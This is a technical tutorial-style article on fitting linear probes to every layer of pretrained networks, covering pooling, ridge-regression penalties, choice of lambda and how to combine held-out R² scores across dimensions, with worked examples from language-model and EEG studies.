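# Linear probes at every layer: finding where a pretrained network encodes a property

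## What does a linear probe at each layer measure?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the network's intermediate values. The property might be a word's part of speech, or the strength of slow waves in a recording of brain activity. Researchers usually fit one probe at each layer and plot the scores against depth. This plot, called the layer curve, shows how well such a simple model can predict the property at each layer, and the layer with the highest score is the peak layer. The method is appealing partly because it doesn't change the network, so researchers can use it on a network that someone else trained for another purpose.

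### From an input to one vector per layer

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a nonlinear function to them, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights in those sums. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it outputs for a given input.

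A layer outputs many vectors at once. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token at every layer. A convolutional network for images keeps a grid of vectors, one per patch of the picture. A linear model needs a single vector of fixed length, however many tokens the sentence has. Reducing the many vectors to one is called pooling.

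The usual ways to get one vector per input are simple. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), which probes every layer of a range of language models, uses the vector of a special "class" token, the vector of the last token, or the mean over all tokens. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), average pooling over the grid is standard in convolutional networks, and a class token is standard in vision transformers. Pooling can also be learned. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling, in which a trained query vector scores each token and the scores become weights in an average. Because those weights depend on the activations, the probe as a whole is not strictly linear.

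The choice of pooling rule can change the result, so a layer curve depends on the rule as well as the network. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared several pooling rules in two large language models. On one dataset, averaging the last five or ten tokens sometimes did slightly better at middle layers than using only the last token. On another dataset, averaging was less stable and often did worse.

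### Frozen weights and three sets of data

Researchers freeze the network while they fit the probes, so fitting changes only the probes' own weights. Usually they run the network once over the dataset, save the activations and fit all the probes to them.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), for example, probes 12 layers in each of three networks pretrained on electroencephalograms (EEG, electrical recordings from the scalp). At each layer, mean pooling over channels, patches and time leaves 200 numbers per stretch of recording. The probes are trained on these numbers by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to predict 63 features that clinicians and neuroscientists had already defined by hand, such as the power in a given frequency band.

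The study splits each dataset into training, validation and test sets. It fits the probe on the training set, chooses the penalty strength and peak layer on the validation set, and reports the score on the test set. All of one person's recordings stay in the same set, since otherwise a probe could score well by identifying the person.

### The 2016 experiments

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, list several groups that had the idea at about the same time, and trace it to neuroscientists who had been training classifiers on brain activity since the early 2000s. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A thermometer measures temperature without altering it, and their probes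 likewise sent no signal back into the network. Fitting a linear classifier is also a convex problem, with no false optima, so the result does not depend on chance.

Alain and Bengio's best-known curve of probe error by depth comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier built from 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. The probes predicted the same 1,000 ImageNet categories that the network was trained to predict. Validation error was 0.99 at the raw input, which is about what random guessing gives, then 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. Error rose at only one step, from 0.76 to 0.77. They found this regularity surprising because training directly pushes only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable.

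Some of the slope probably comes from the pooling. Averaging each channel over height and width left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last, so the early probes had much less to work with. A steady climb is also not the general rule. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that sentiment is easiest to read in the middle layers of language models and becomes harder to read after that. ResNet-50's probes were predicting what the network itself had to output, which is about the most favourable case for a curve that rises all the way.

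### Less information, better readings

The rise is puzzling on its face. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The data processing inequality states that computation cannot increase it. Each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's activation and nothing else, so for a property T, an input X and successive activations h₁, h₂ and so on,

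I(T; X) ≥ I(T; h₁) ≥ I(T; h₂) ≥ …

Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of the savannah that may or may not contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information. Any of that information present in the tenth layer was already present in the ninth layer and in the pixels. Yet a linear probe at the tenth layer often predicts the answer more accurately than one at the ninth.

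In language models the inequality is close to an equality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the text model BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. With unlimited computing power, one could then recover a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the standard design of generative language model, any two different prompts produce different last-token vectors at the final layer, with probability one over the random starting weights, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. They also made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

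Convolutional networks do seem to lose detail. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct patches of each layer's input from that layer's output. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50, the share of the variance they could recover fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, counting only filters wider than one pixel. Their main decoder was linear, so these figures are lower bounds on what survives. Yet the image's category becomes steadily easier to read through the layers of ResNet-50.

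How much information is present is a separate question from how easy it is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by printing the raw bytes of a lion photograph next to the photograph itself. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

A toy network illustrates this with numbers. Let the input x be −2, −1, 1 or 2, each equally likely, and let the property be its size, |x|. The best linear prediction of |x| from x is 1.5 for every input. The first layer has two ReLU units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), whose sum is exactly |x|. The second layer has a single unit that computes this sum. R², the share of the variance in |x| that a linear probe predicts, is therefore 0 at the input and 1 at both layers.

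| Activation | R² for the size, \|x\| | R² for x itself |
|---|---|---|
| input: x | 0 | 1 |
| layer 1: a, b | 1 | 1 |
| layer 2: a + b | 1 | 0 |

The input already determines the size of x, so the first layer adds no information about it. The nonlinear step only makes it possible to compute the size with a weighted sum. The second layer then removes the sign of x, but the probe for size scores as well as before.

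Even random weights can make classes easier for a linear probe to separate. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before any training, test error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this distinction into a definition. Fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use. The usable information in X about Y is the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when a predictor from V gets to see X:

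I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V attains, without X in the first term and with X in the second. If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. Their example is decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns something only from the plain text. If V consists of linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the total variance of Y, so a linear probe's R² measures the information available to a reader who can only take weighted sums.

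The inequality holds for whole layers, but not necessarily for pooled activations. A single token's vector at layer five depends on other tokens' vectors at layer four, so it can contain information that the same token's vector lacked one layer earlier. Before the first layer, the last token's vector reflects only that token and perhaps its position. A rising curve for last-token activations therefore combines the effect of information reaching that position with the effect of information already there becoming easier to read.

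A weak probe, such as a linear one, can underestimate how much information a representation contains, so Pimentel and colleagues argued that anyone who wants to measure that amount should use the strongest probe available. But they also showed that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network, because the result would be the same for any representation that keeps the whole sentence. They proposed that the field instead study how easily information can be extracted. Neuroscientists call the same problem "decoding from the retina". As Ivanova and colleagues explain, a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects.

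The usual argument for linear probes is that a weighted sum resembles what the next stage of processing could pick up directly. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation, but note that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so later layers may extract things that a linear probe misses. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues instead labelled the pieces on the same board by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a probe at a middle layer reached 99%.

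Results from *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) illustrate the difference between a property being present in data and being accessible to a linear classifier. Liang, Cheng and Wajid gave eight language models plain-text descriptions of engineering sketches and probed for the relation between two shapes (parallel, tangent and so on, eight classes in all). A linear classifier trained on the raw geometric numbers scored 0.372, where chance is 0.125. Boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear, scored about 0.70 on the same numbers. Linear probes on the models' activations peaked between 0.678 and 0.720. The input already contained the relations, and the models made them roughly as accessible to a linear probe as they were to the trees in the raw numbers.

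### Two senses of "encoding"

A layer encodes a property when a linear probe trained on that layer's activations predicts the property on held-out data better than stated controls do. The network uses the property when changing the property's internal representation changes the output accordingly. Encoding does not imply use, because a probe's score measures how well the probe predicts the property from the activations, not what later layers do with them.

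Neuroscientists use "encoding" differently. Their "encoding models" predict neural activity from properties, and they would call the probes described so far "decoding models". In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) applied the encoding approach to language and speech models, calling their method an "encoding probe". They predict a layer's activations from many properties at once, then drop one set of properties and measure how much worse the prediction gets. This puts different properties on a common scale, which decoding scores lack, and accounts for overlap between them, such as that between a word's identity and its grammatical category. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still read phonetic information, but dropping the phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction, so that information accounted for a negligible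 part of the variation in the activations. The results depend on which properties the researchers include, and the method is as observational as ordinary probing.

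## How is a ridge-regression probe fitted, and what does its penalty do?

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. Ordinary least squares picks the values that minimise the squared error on the training rows, and ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), least squares is unstable when the inputs correlate strongly or when the number of inputs is close to the number of rows, so small changes in the data produce large changes in the weights. Activations often meet both conditions.

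### The objective and its solution

Let A be the matrix of activations at one layer, with n rows (one per input) and d columns. Let Y hold the property's values for the same rows, with one column per dimension of the property. Subtract each column's training mean from both matrices. The ridge weights W then minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the penalty λ is a number the researcher sets. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so AᵀAW + λW = AᵀY, and therefore

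W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this formula at every layer of several language models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from their names.

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. Any positive λ makes the matrix in brackets invertible, so the weights have a unique solution even when the activation matrix has more columns than rows. For example, *The Advantages of Fresh Sketching for Ridge Regression* (2026) fits a ridge probe to 100 examples, each with 102,400 numbers from 20 layers of a language model. After centring, the 100 rows span only 99 dimensions, so without a penalty, infinitely many weight vectors would fit them equally well.

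Centring accounts for the constant, which is not penalised. If the constant were penalised, predictions would be pulled towards zero instead of towards the property's training mean. In the formula, each column of W depends only on the corresponding column of Y, so a ridge probe for a property with six dimensions is six separate regressions that share a λ.

### The weight on each direction

The penalty's effect is hard to see in the matrix formula, so *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) rewrites the problem in terms of principal directions. These are perpendicular axes through the cloud of training activations, chosen so that coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated. The objective therefore splits into d separate problems with one weight each.

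Take one principal direction. Let zⱼ be row j's coordinate along it and fⱼ the centred value of the property. The weight w on that direction minimises

Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σzⱼfⱼ / (Σzⱼ² + λ). Dividing top and bottom by n turns the sums into a covariance and a variance:

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Without the penalty, the weight would be cov(z, f) / var(z). Ridge regression therefore multiplies the least-squares weight by a shrinkage factor, var(z) / (var(z) + λ/n). This factor is close to 1 when the direction's variance is far above λ/n, one half when the two are equal, and close to 0 when the variance is far below λ/n. So λ/n acts as a gradual cut-off on variance. In a probe that Emneby and colleagues fitted to the language model Llama-2-7B, λ was 10,000 and n was 8,000, so the cut-off was 1.25. The principal direction with the largest variance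 had a variance of 25,570, so the penalty left its weight practically unchanged.

Least squares can give large weights to low-variance directions that have nothing to do with the property. Let z be the activation's coordinate along such a direction and f the property's value. In a finite sample, their covariance will still not be exactly zero. With n independent rows, it will typically be about sd(z)·sd(f)/√n, where sd is the standard deviation. Least squares divides this covariance by var(z), so the weight is about sd(f) / (sd(z)·√n), which grows without limit as sd(z) approaches zero.

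With 10,000 rows, a property of standard deviation 1 and no penalty, a direction unrelated to the property gets a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 10 if its standard deviation is 0.001. Ridge regression with λ = 100 hardly changes the first weight and cuts the second to about 0.001.

A weight of 10 on a coordinate that hardly varies doesn't change any one prediction much. With n training rows, each unrelated direction improves the training fit by about 1/n by chance, whether its variance is high or low, and the harm comes from having many such directions. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per activation at each layer. Emneby and colleagues probed one layer for the birth years of 8,000 named people, with the years scaled to a variance of 1. On an 80/20 split, the least-squares probe had a mean squared error of 0.05 on its training rows and 0.38 on the held-out rows.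 Classical theory for normally distributed inputs predicts that the held-out error exceeds the training error by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n)², which is 7.7 for d = 4,096 columns and n = 6,400 rows. The observed factor was 7.6, so ordinary overfitting accounts for the whole gap. A ridge probe had an error of 0.27 on the training rows and 0.28 on the held-out rows. For 3,976 of the 4,096 directions, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero, so nearly all of them looked like noise.

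The penalty also shrinks real signal in low-variance directions as much as it shrinks noise. Emneby and colleagues' other test case was a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The probes predicted the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far. When fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, the least-squares probe had over 91% of its squared weight on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Yet on a held-out split, least squares had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error (0.00043 against 0.0049), so a probe with a large weight on a low-variance direction can still predict well. In both test cases they had picked λ for its effect when they intervened on the network, so ridge might have done better with a λ picked for prediction.

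When λ/n is much larger than every variance, the denominator is nearly the same for all directions, so the weights are tiny and nearly proportional to the covariances. The probe points along the direction that covaries most with the property, but its predictions stay close to the training mean. Even with this heavy penalty, a high-variance direction gets almost no weight if it is unrelated to the property.

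### Putting activations on a common scale

The penalty's effect depends on the size of λ/n relative to the activations' variance, so the result depends on the units of the activations. If one coordinate is multiplied by 10, least squares divides its weight by 10 and makes the same predictions. In ridge regression, the smaller weight also incurs a hundredth of the penalty, so the fit relies more on that coordinate. The usual remedy, according to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), is to standardise the inputs first by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

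The effect of a fixed λ depends on the scale of the activations, which matters when comparing probe scores across layers. In most transformers each layer adds its output to a running total, so activations tend to grow with depth. If the activations at layer 20 were exactly ten times those at layer 2, the same λ would be a hundred times weaker at layer 20 relative to the variances. The two layers could then get different scores even though their activations differ only in scale.

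The means and standard deviations should come from the training rows alone, so that no information about the validation and test rows enters the fit. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, compute them this way at each layer for penalised logistic probes, the equivalent of ridge regression for yes-or-no properties. They apply the same statistics to the validation and test rows, and set the standard deviation of a constant coordinate to 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

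Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of 1, but the variances along the principal directions can still differ. They average 1 across the d directions, but because coordinates correlate, a few may be far above 1 and many near zero. The penalty therefore still shrinks the probe's weights more along low-variance directions than along high-variance ones.

Statisticians disagree about whether to standardise. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) points out that standardising is equivalent to penalising each original coordinate in proportion to its variance. This makes a single λ more appropriate for all coordinates, but it can discard signal in the differences between variances and cause instability by inflating coordinates that hardly vary. A milder option is to tie the penalty to the overall scale of the inputs. *PRISM* (2026), which uses ridge regression to calibrate automated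 judges, leaves its columns unstandardised and sets λ/n to a multiple γ of their average variance. Applied to a layer's activations, this rule would cancel any growth in overall scale with depth and preserve the relative sizes of the coordinates.

If the researcher multiplies one column of the property matrix Y by 10 and keeps λ fixed, the weights and predictions for that column also grow tenfold. Its squared error and variance both grow a hundredfold, so its R² stays the same. But the rescaling can change which λ the researcher selects if the selection is based on the sum of squared errors across dimensions.

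Suppose a property has two dimensions, each with variance 1, and we choose one λ for both by minimising their total squared error on validation data. At λ = 1 the errors are 0.20 and 0.60, which total 0.80. At λ = 100 they are 0.30 and 0.45, which total 0.75, so we choose λ = 100. If we record the first dimension in millimetres instead of centimetres, its errors become 20 and 30. The totals are then 20.60 and 30.45, so we choose λ = 1, and the second dimension's R² falls from 0.55 to 0.40 although its own units haven't changed. Standardising each dimension, or choosing λ by average R², prevents this.

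### The same λ on 71,180 rows and on 109

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* tries penalties of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on all its datasets, which vary widely in size. The sleep dataset has 71,180 training rows, each a 30-second stretch of recording, and the smallest, a seizure-type dataset called TUSL, has 109. The activations have 200 standardised coordinates in both cases.

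If the loss is a sum of squares, as in the formulas above, the same penalty grid produces very different amounts of shrinkage on the two datasets. The table gives the shrinkage factor for a direction with variance 0.01.

| λ | λ/n, sleep (71,180 rows) | Shrinkage factor | λ/n, TUSL (109 rows) | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000014 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.000014 | 1.00 | 0.009 | 0.52 |
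| 10 | 0.00014 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

On the sleep data, the probe keeps 88% of its least-squares weight on this fairly low-variance direction even under the strongest penalty, so the four candidate penalties give nearly the same probe. On TUSL, their effect ranges from barely shrinking the weight to almost completely removing it. At λ = 100 on TUSL, even a direction of average variance (1) loses about half its weight.

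If the software uses the mean of the squared errors instead of the sum, λ takes the place of λ/n. The direction of variance 0.01 would then keep 9% of its least-squares weight at λ = 0.1 and 0.01% at λ = 100, on both datasets. The audit's description of its probes fits either convention. A reported λ therefore means little without the convention, the number of rows and the scaling of the activations.

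λ/n need not be equal across datasets. In the Bayesian reading of ridge regression, the weights have a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and the ideal λ for a summed loss is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights. That ratio does not depend on n, so λ/n should fall as data accumulate and the prior matters less. With 71,180 independent rows and 200 coordinates, least squares would overfit by well under 1%, and a nearly flat grid would do no harm. But the sleep rows are not independent, because they come from 3,559 continuous sequences of 20 epochs, and neighbouring half-minutes of sleep resemble each other. The effective number of rows is therefore smaller than 71,180, and the best penalty may be larger than the grid allows.

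On TUSL, where the coordinates outnumber the rows, the penalty strongly affects the result. A property that scores lower on TUSL than on the sleep data may be harder to read there, or there may be too few rows to estimate the weights. Comparing layers within one dataset calls for similar but less caution. All 12 layers have the same n, and standardising gives them the same total variance, but one layer may concentrate that variance in a few directions while another spreads it widely. A fixed λ then shrinks their weights by different amounts, which is a reason to choose λ separately at every layer, as the EEG audit does.

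Computing λ/n also helps in judging published results. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) compared ridge regression with least squares on a network that generates molecules, and reported that ridge raised R² by an average of 0.034 over 14 chemical properties. They had about 635,000 training rows and 256 coordinates. Even at λ = 1,000, the largest value in the grid they list for ridge, λ/n would be only 0.0016, and least squares would barely overfit with that many rows per coordinate. The gain probably comes from another difference between the ridge and least-squares fits.

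### Choosing λ

Researchers cannot choose λ by training error, because it is always lowest at λ = 0. They need to measure error on rows that the probe was not fitted to, which they can get in several ways.

With plenty of data, the simplest way to choose λ is to use a separate validation set. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which probes networks pretrained on brain scans, fits ridge probes on the training rows for values of λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁵, keeps the one with the lowest squared error on the validation rows, and tests it without refitting. Gao and colleagues instead refit on the training and validation rows together, which uses all the labels but changes n. Because their loss is a mean, they multiply λ by the ratio of the old number of rows to the new one to keep the balance between data and penalty. Across 36 combinations of language model and dataset, tuning λ this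 way raised test accuracy by 3.52 percentage points averaged over layers, and by 3.08 points at the best layer, compared with a fixed λ of one over the number of training rows.

Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no separate validation set. It predicts each row from a probe fitted to all the others. For most models this means n separate fits, but for ridge regression an exact shortcut exists, which *Ridge Regularization* (2020) sets out. Fit once to all the rows, and let eᵢ be the ordinary residual of row i. The error that row i would have had if left out is

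eᵢ / (1 − Hᵢᵢ), with H = A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ

Hᵢᵢ, the row's leverage, measures how strongly the row's value affects its own prediction. If the fit includes an unpenalised constant, the denominator is smaller by a further 1/n. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ this way. The method involves no randomness, and *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023) describes it as nearly unbiased. With few rows, though, a handful of unusual ones can influence the choice of λ, a problem that *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) examines.

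Leave-one-out cross-validation also favours too small a penalty when rows come in groups. For example, it holds out one half-minute of sleep but trains on the half-minutes around it. Here too, each person's recordings should be held out together.

Cross-validation with five or ten folds makes such grouping easy, but the chosen λ depends on how the rows are split. *To tune or not to tune* (2021), which studies penalised logistic regression in small datasets, notes that ten-fold selection gives different values of λ for different random splits, and that repeating it several times and taking a quantile of the results makes the choice more stable.

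Nested cross-validation chooses λ and also produces a test score from the same limited data. An outer loop holds out each fold in turn for testing, and an inner loop chooses λ using the remaining folds. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, used eight outer and five inner folds on 720 images. That study predicted the activity of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue in an fMRI scan) from a network's activations, which is the reverse of probing but uses the same regression. The inner loop may choose a different λ for each outer fold, so the final score describes the fitting procedure rather than any single probe.

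If a property has several dimensions, they can share one λ or each have their own, since each column of W has its own solution. Leutenegger chose one λ per voxel, as did *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), which also repeated the search when refitting at the selected layer. By default, *RidgeCV* in the Python library scikit-learn uses one λ for all targets. The EEG audit chooses one λ for each property at each layer, shared by up to six columns, such as the property's mean and maximum over channels. Separate penalties suit dimensions with different noise levels, but each choice then rests on less evidence. A shared λ is therefore probably safer on a small dataset like TUSL, which has only 86 validation rows.

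The score used to choose λ also matters. In simulations with the dimensions of the fMRI dataset, Leutenegger compared choosing λ by squared error with choosing it by the correlation between predicted and observed responses. For reliable voxels, a substantial share of the selections by correlation fell on the lowest value in the grid, however strong the simulated signal was, while none of the selections by squared error did. λ mainly sets the size of the predictions, which correlation ignores, so correlation gives no well-defined best value within the grid. Leutenegger therefore selected λ by squared error, even though the study reports correlations.

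The EEG audit selects the penalty by R², with negative values replaced by zero. This score depends on the size of the predictions, but if all four candidates do worse than predicting the mean, they all score zero and the software's tie-breaking rule determines the choice. Unclipped R² would still rank them, and would usually favour the strongest penalty.

### When λ lands on the edge of the grid

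If the selected λ is the smallest or largest value tried, the best value may lie outside the grid. The first step is to extend the grid in that direction and check the validation error again.

At the low end of the λ grid, the error often stops changing. Once λ/n is far below the variance of every direction that matters, any smaller λ gives practically the same probe, so selecting a value at this edge of the grid is harmless. To check for this, Leutenegger also tried 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ whenever a reliable voxel's λ landed on the lowest grid value, 10⁻⁶. If the squared error improved by less than 0.1%, the selection counted as a plateau and was kept; otherwise that part of the analysis would be excluded. In the main analysis, all 26 selections at the edge were plateaus, and the largest improvement was under 0.01%. Leutenegger adopted this test only after an earlier, stricter rule had stopped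 a pilot run, but it changed no scores.

If the selected λ is the largest in the grid, the layer may contain no readable signal, so that the best prediction is the mean. Extending the grid will then move the predictions closer to the mean and R² closer to zero. Or the signal may be real and the grid too short, in which case a larger λ will raise the score. It is easy to use a short grid by accident, since scikit-learn's default contains only 0.1, 1 and 10. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which compares probes on language models with probes on simpler word statistics, searches up to 10³ for most of its inputs but up to 10⁵ for transformer activations.

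The worst case for a layer curve is when the selected λ is at the edge of the grid for some layers but not others. The layers at the edge then get lower scores than they should, and the peak can move for a reason unrelated to the network. Defining the grid in terms of λ/n makes this less likely. On standardised activations, a grid of λ/n from 0.0001 to 10 would cover the range from almost no shrinkage to almost complete shrinkage for directions with variances between 0.01 and 1. This corresponds to λ from about 7 to 700,000 on the sleep data, and from about 0.01 to 1,100 on TUSL.

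In *Fractional ridge regression*, Rokem and Kay (2020) have the researcher specify the length of the penalised weight vector as a fraction of the unpenalised vector's length. The software then finds the λ that gives this fraction, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a range of λ. Fractions spread between 0 and 1 cover the full range of shrinkage on any dataset and at any layer, and each fraction gives a different probe.

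## How is the fit scored when the property has several dimensions?

A ridge probe for a property with six dimensions makes six predictions per input, but a layer curve needs one number per layer. Researchers usually compute a held-out R² for each dimension and then combine the results. How they combine them can change which layer scores highest.

### Held-out R² and its negative values

Take one dimension of the property. Let yᵢ be its true values on rows outside the training set, pᵢ the probe's predictions, and c a constant, usually a mean of the property. Then

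R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − c)²

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R2*, define this score by comparing a model that uses the inputs with one that always predicts the mean. A score of 1 means the probe's predictions are perfect, and a score of 0 means they are no better than predicting the mean every time.

Least squares with a constant term cannot do worse on its training rows than predicting their mean, so R² lies between 0 and 1 on those rows, but it has no lower limit on new rows. The documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* gives an example with true values 1, 2, 3 and predictions 3, 2, 1. The squared errors sum to 8, while always predicting the mean would give a sum of 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

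Overfitting is a common cause of negative scores. Each unrelated direction lowers the training error and raises the held-out error by about the same amount. So with TUSL's 109 training rows, ten such directions, no shrinkage and no real signal, the expected R² is about −0.1. A shift between the training rows and the new rows can also make the score negative.

Negative scores are not rare. The methods blog Data Colada discusses an analysis of 15 research sites in which the median R² was 0.051 on the data used for fitting and −0.128 under cross-validation. The analysts attributed this to overfitting, but the blog questions that explanation.

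### Training mean or test mean

The constant c can be the mean of the training rows or the mean of the rows being scored. The second is the best possible constant for those rows, so it is the harder baseline to beat. For m scored rows with mean ȳ,

Σ(yᵢ − c)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + m(ȳ − c)²

The last term is zero if c = ȳ and positive otherwise, so using the training mean always gives an equal or higher R². If the training and test means are half a standard deviation apart and the probe's mean squared error is 0.80 times the variance of the scored rows, R² is 0.20 against the test mean and 1 − 0.80/1.25 = 0.36 against the training mean. A probe that always predicts the training mean scores −0.25 against the test mean and 0 against the training mean.

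The baseline can be the mean of the training data or the mean of the scored rows, and both are in use. Hawinkel and colleagues use the training mean, as does *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which predicts brain recordings from language models. The scikit-learn function receives only the true and predicted values of the scored rows, so it uses the mean of those true values. *External Validation and Prediction Employing the Predictive Squared Correlation Coefficient* (Schüürmann, Ebert and colleagues, 2008) compares the two baselines for models of chemical activity.

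The training mean has the advantage over the test mean that someone could have used it to predict without knowing the test answers. But when the training mean is the baseline, a probe's score rises if it detects that the test group differs from the training group on average, even if it cannot tell members of the test group apart. This matters most when all of each person's recordings stay in one set, because a small group of new people can easily have a different average.

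When a property has several dimensions, the choice of baseline can change which layer scores highest, because switching the baseline rescales each dimension's error by a different factor. This can't happen with one dimension, because every layer's score has the same denominator.

### The standard error of R²

Published R² values often come without a standard error. Hawinkel and colleagues derive one with the delta method, which approximates the variance of a ratio from the variances of its parts. If E is the estimated mean squared error of the probe and B that of the baseline,

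Var(R²) ≈ [Var(E) − 2(1 − R²)Cov(E, B) + (1 − R²)²Var(B)] / B²

The covariance matters because a few extreme rows raise both errors, E and B. In the simulations, the correlation between E and B was close to 1 when the inputs had no predictive value. The terms then nearly cancel, so R² varies much less than either error.

They applied the method to 62 rapeseed plants, predicting traits from the activity of 5,000 genes. The R² was 0.72 for leaf width (standard error 0.07), 0.42 for the number of seeds (standard error 0.20), and 0.19 for the number of leaves (standard error 0.25). With so few plants, the true value behind a middling R² estimate could be anywhere from near zero to quite high.

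For a fixed, well-calibrated probe scored on m independent rows with normally distributed values, the standard error formula simplifies to 2√R²(1 − R²)/√m. If a dimension's true R² is 0.30, its estimated R² has a standard error of about 0.08 on TUSL's 86 validation rows and 0.008 on the sleep dataset's 9,360. The sleep figure is too small because those rows are not independent.

Hawinkel and colleagues give two pieces of advice that also apply to probes. First, they recommend comparing two models of the same outcome by their squared errors directly, which avoids the ratio in R². This applies when comparing probes for the same dimension at two layers. Second, they recommend adding up the squared errors over all cross-validation folds before dividing to get R². Computing R² in each fold against that fold's own variance and then averaging gave scores that were far too low in small samples. A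 small fold can by chance contain very similar values, and dividing by their tiny variance then gives a large negative R².

### Four ways to get one number

Suppose a property has three dimensions. At layer A the probe scores 0.30 on each. At layer B it scores 0.80, 0.20 and −0.60.

| Rule | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Average, then replace a negative result with zero | 0.30 | 0.13 |
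| Average weighted by variance (first dimension 4, others 1) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Replace negative scores with zero, then average | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The plain average peaks at layer A. Clipping each dimension before averaging moves the peak to layer B, even though the network and probes are the same. Clipping after averaging makes no difference here, because it only affects layers with a negative average, which all become tied at zero.

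Weighting by variance is the same as adding up the squared errors over all dimensions and dividing by the total variance. The result depends on the units, as does the choice of a shared λ based on total squared error. This weighting is reasonable if the dimensions share a meaningful unit, such as the three coordinates of a position in space. For latitude and longitude worldwide, it would mostly measure longitude, which has twice the range. Older versions of scikit-learn weighted by variance by default, and version 0.19 switched to the plain average, so the same line of code can give different scores in different versions.

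*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* clips the score for each dimension, then averages the scores with equal weights. For most of its features, the dimensions are six summaries of the values across electrodes: the mean, standard deviation, median, lower and upper quartiles, and maximum. The paper scales these columns by their median and interquartile range, which does not give them equal variances. A column with a few extreme values keeps a large variance, so equal weighting is probably safer here than weighting by variance.

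Clipping negative scores to zero raises the average by the total size of those scores divided by the number of dimensions. If two layers have the same plain average, the one whose negative scores have the larger total size therefore gets the higher clipped average. This favours layers where some dimensions are very readable over layers where all of them are moderately readable, which may be what the researcher wants.

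### Why researchers clip

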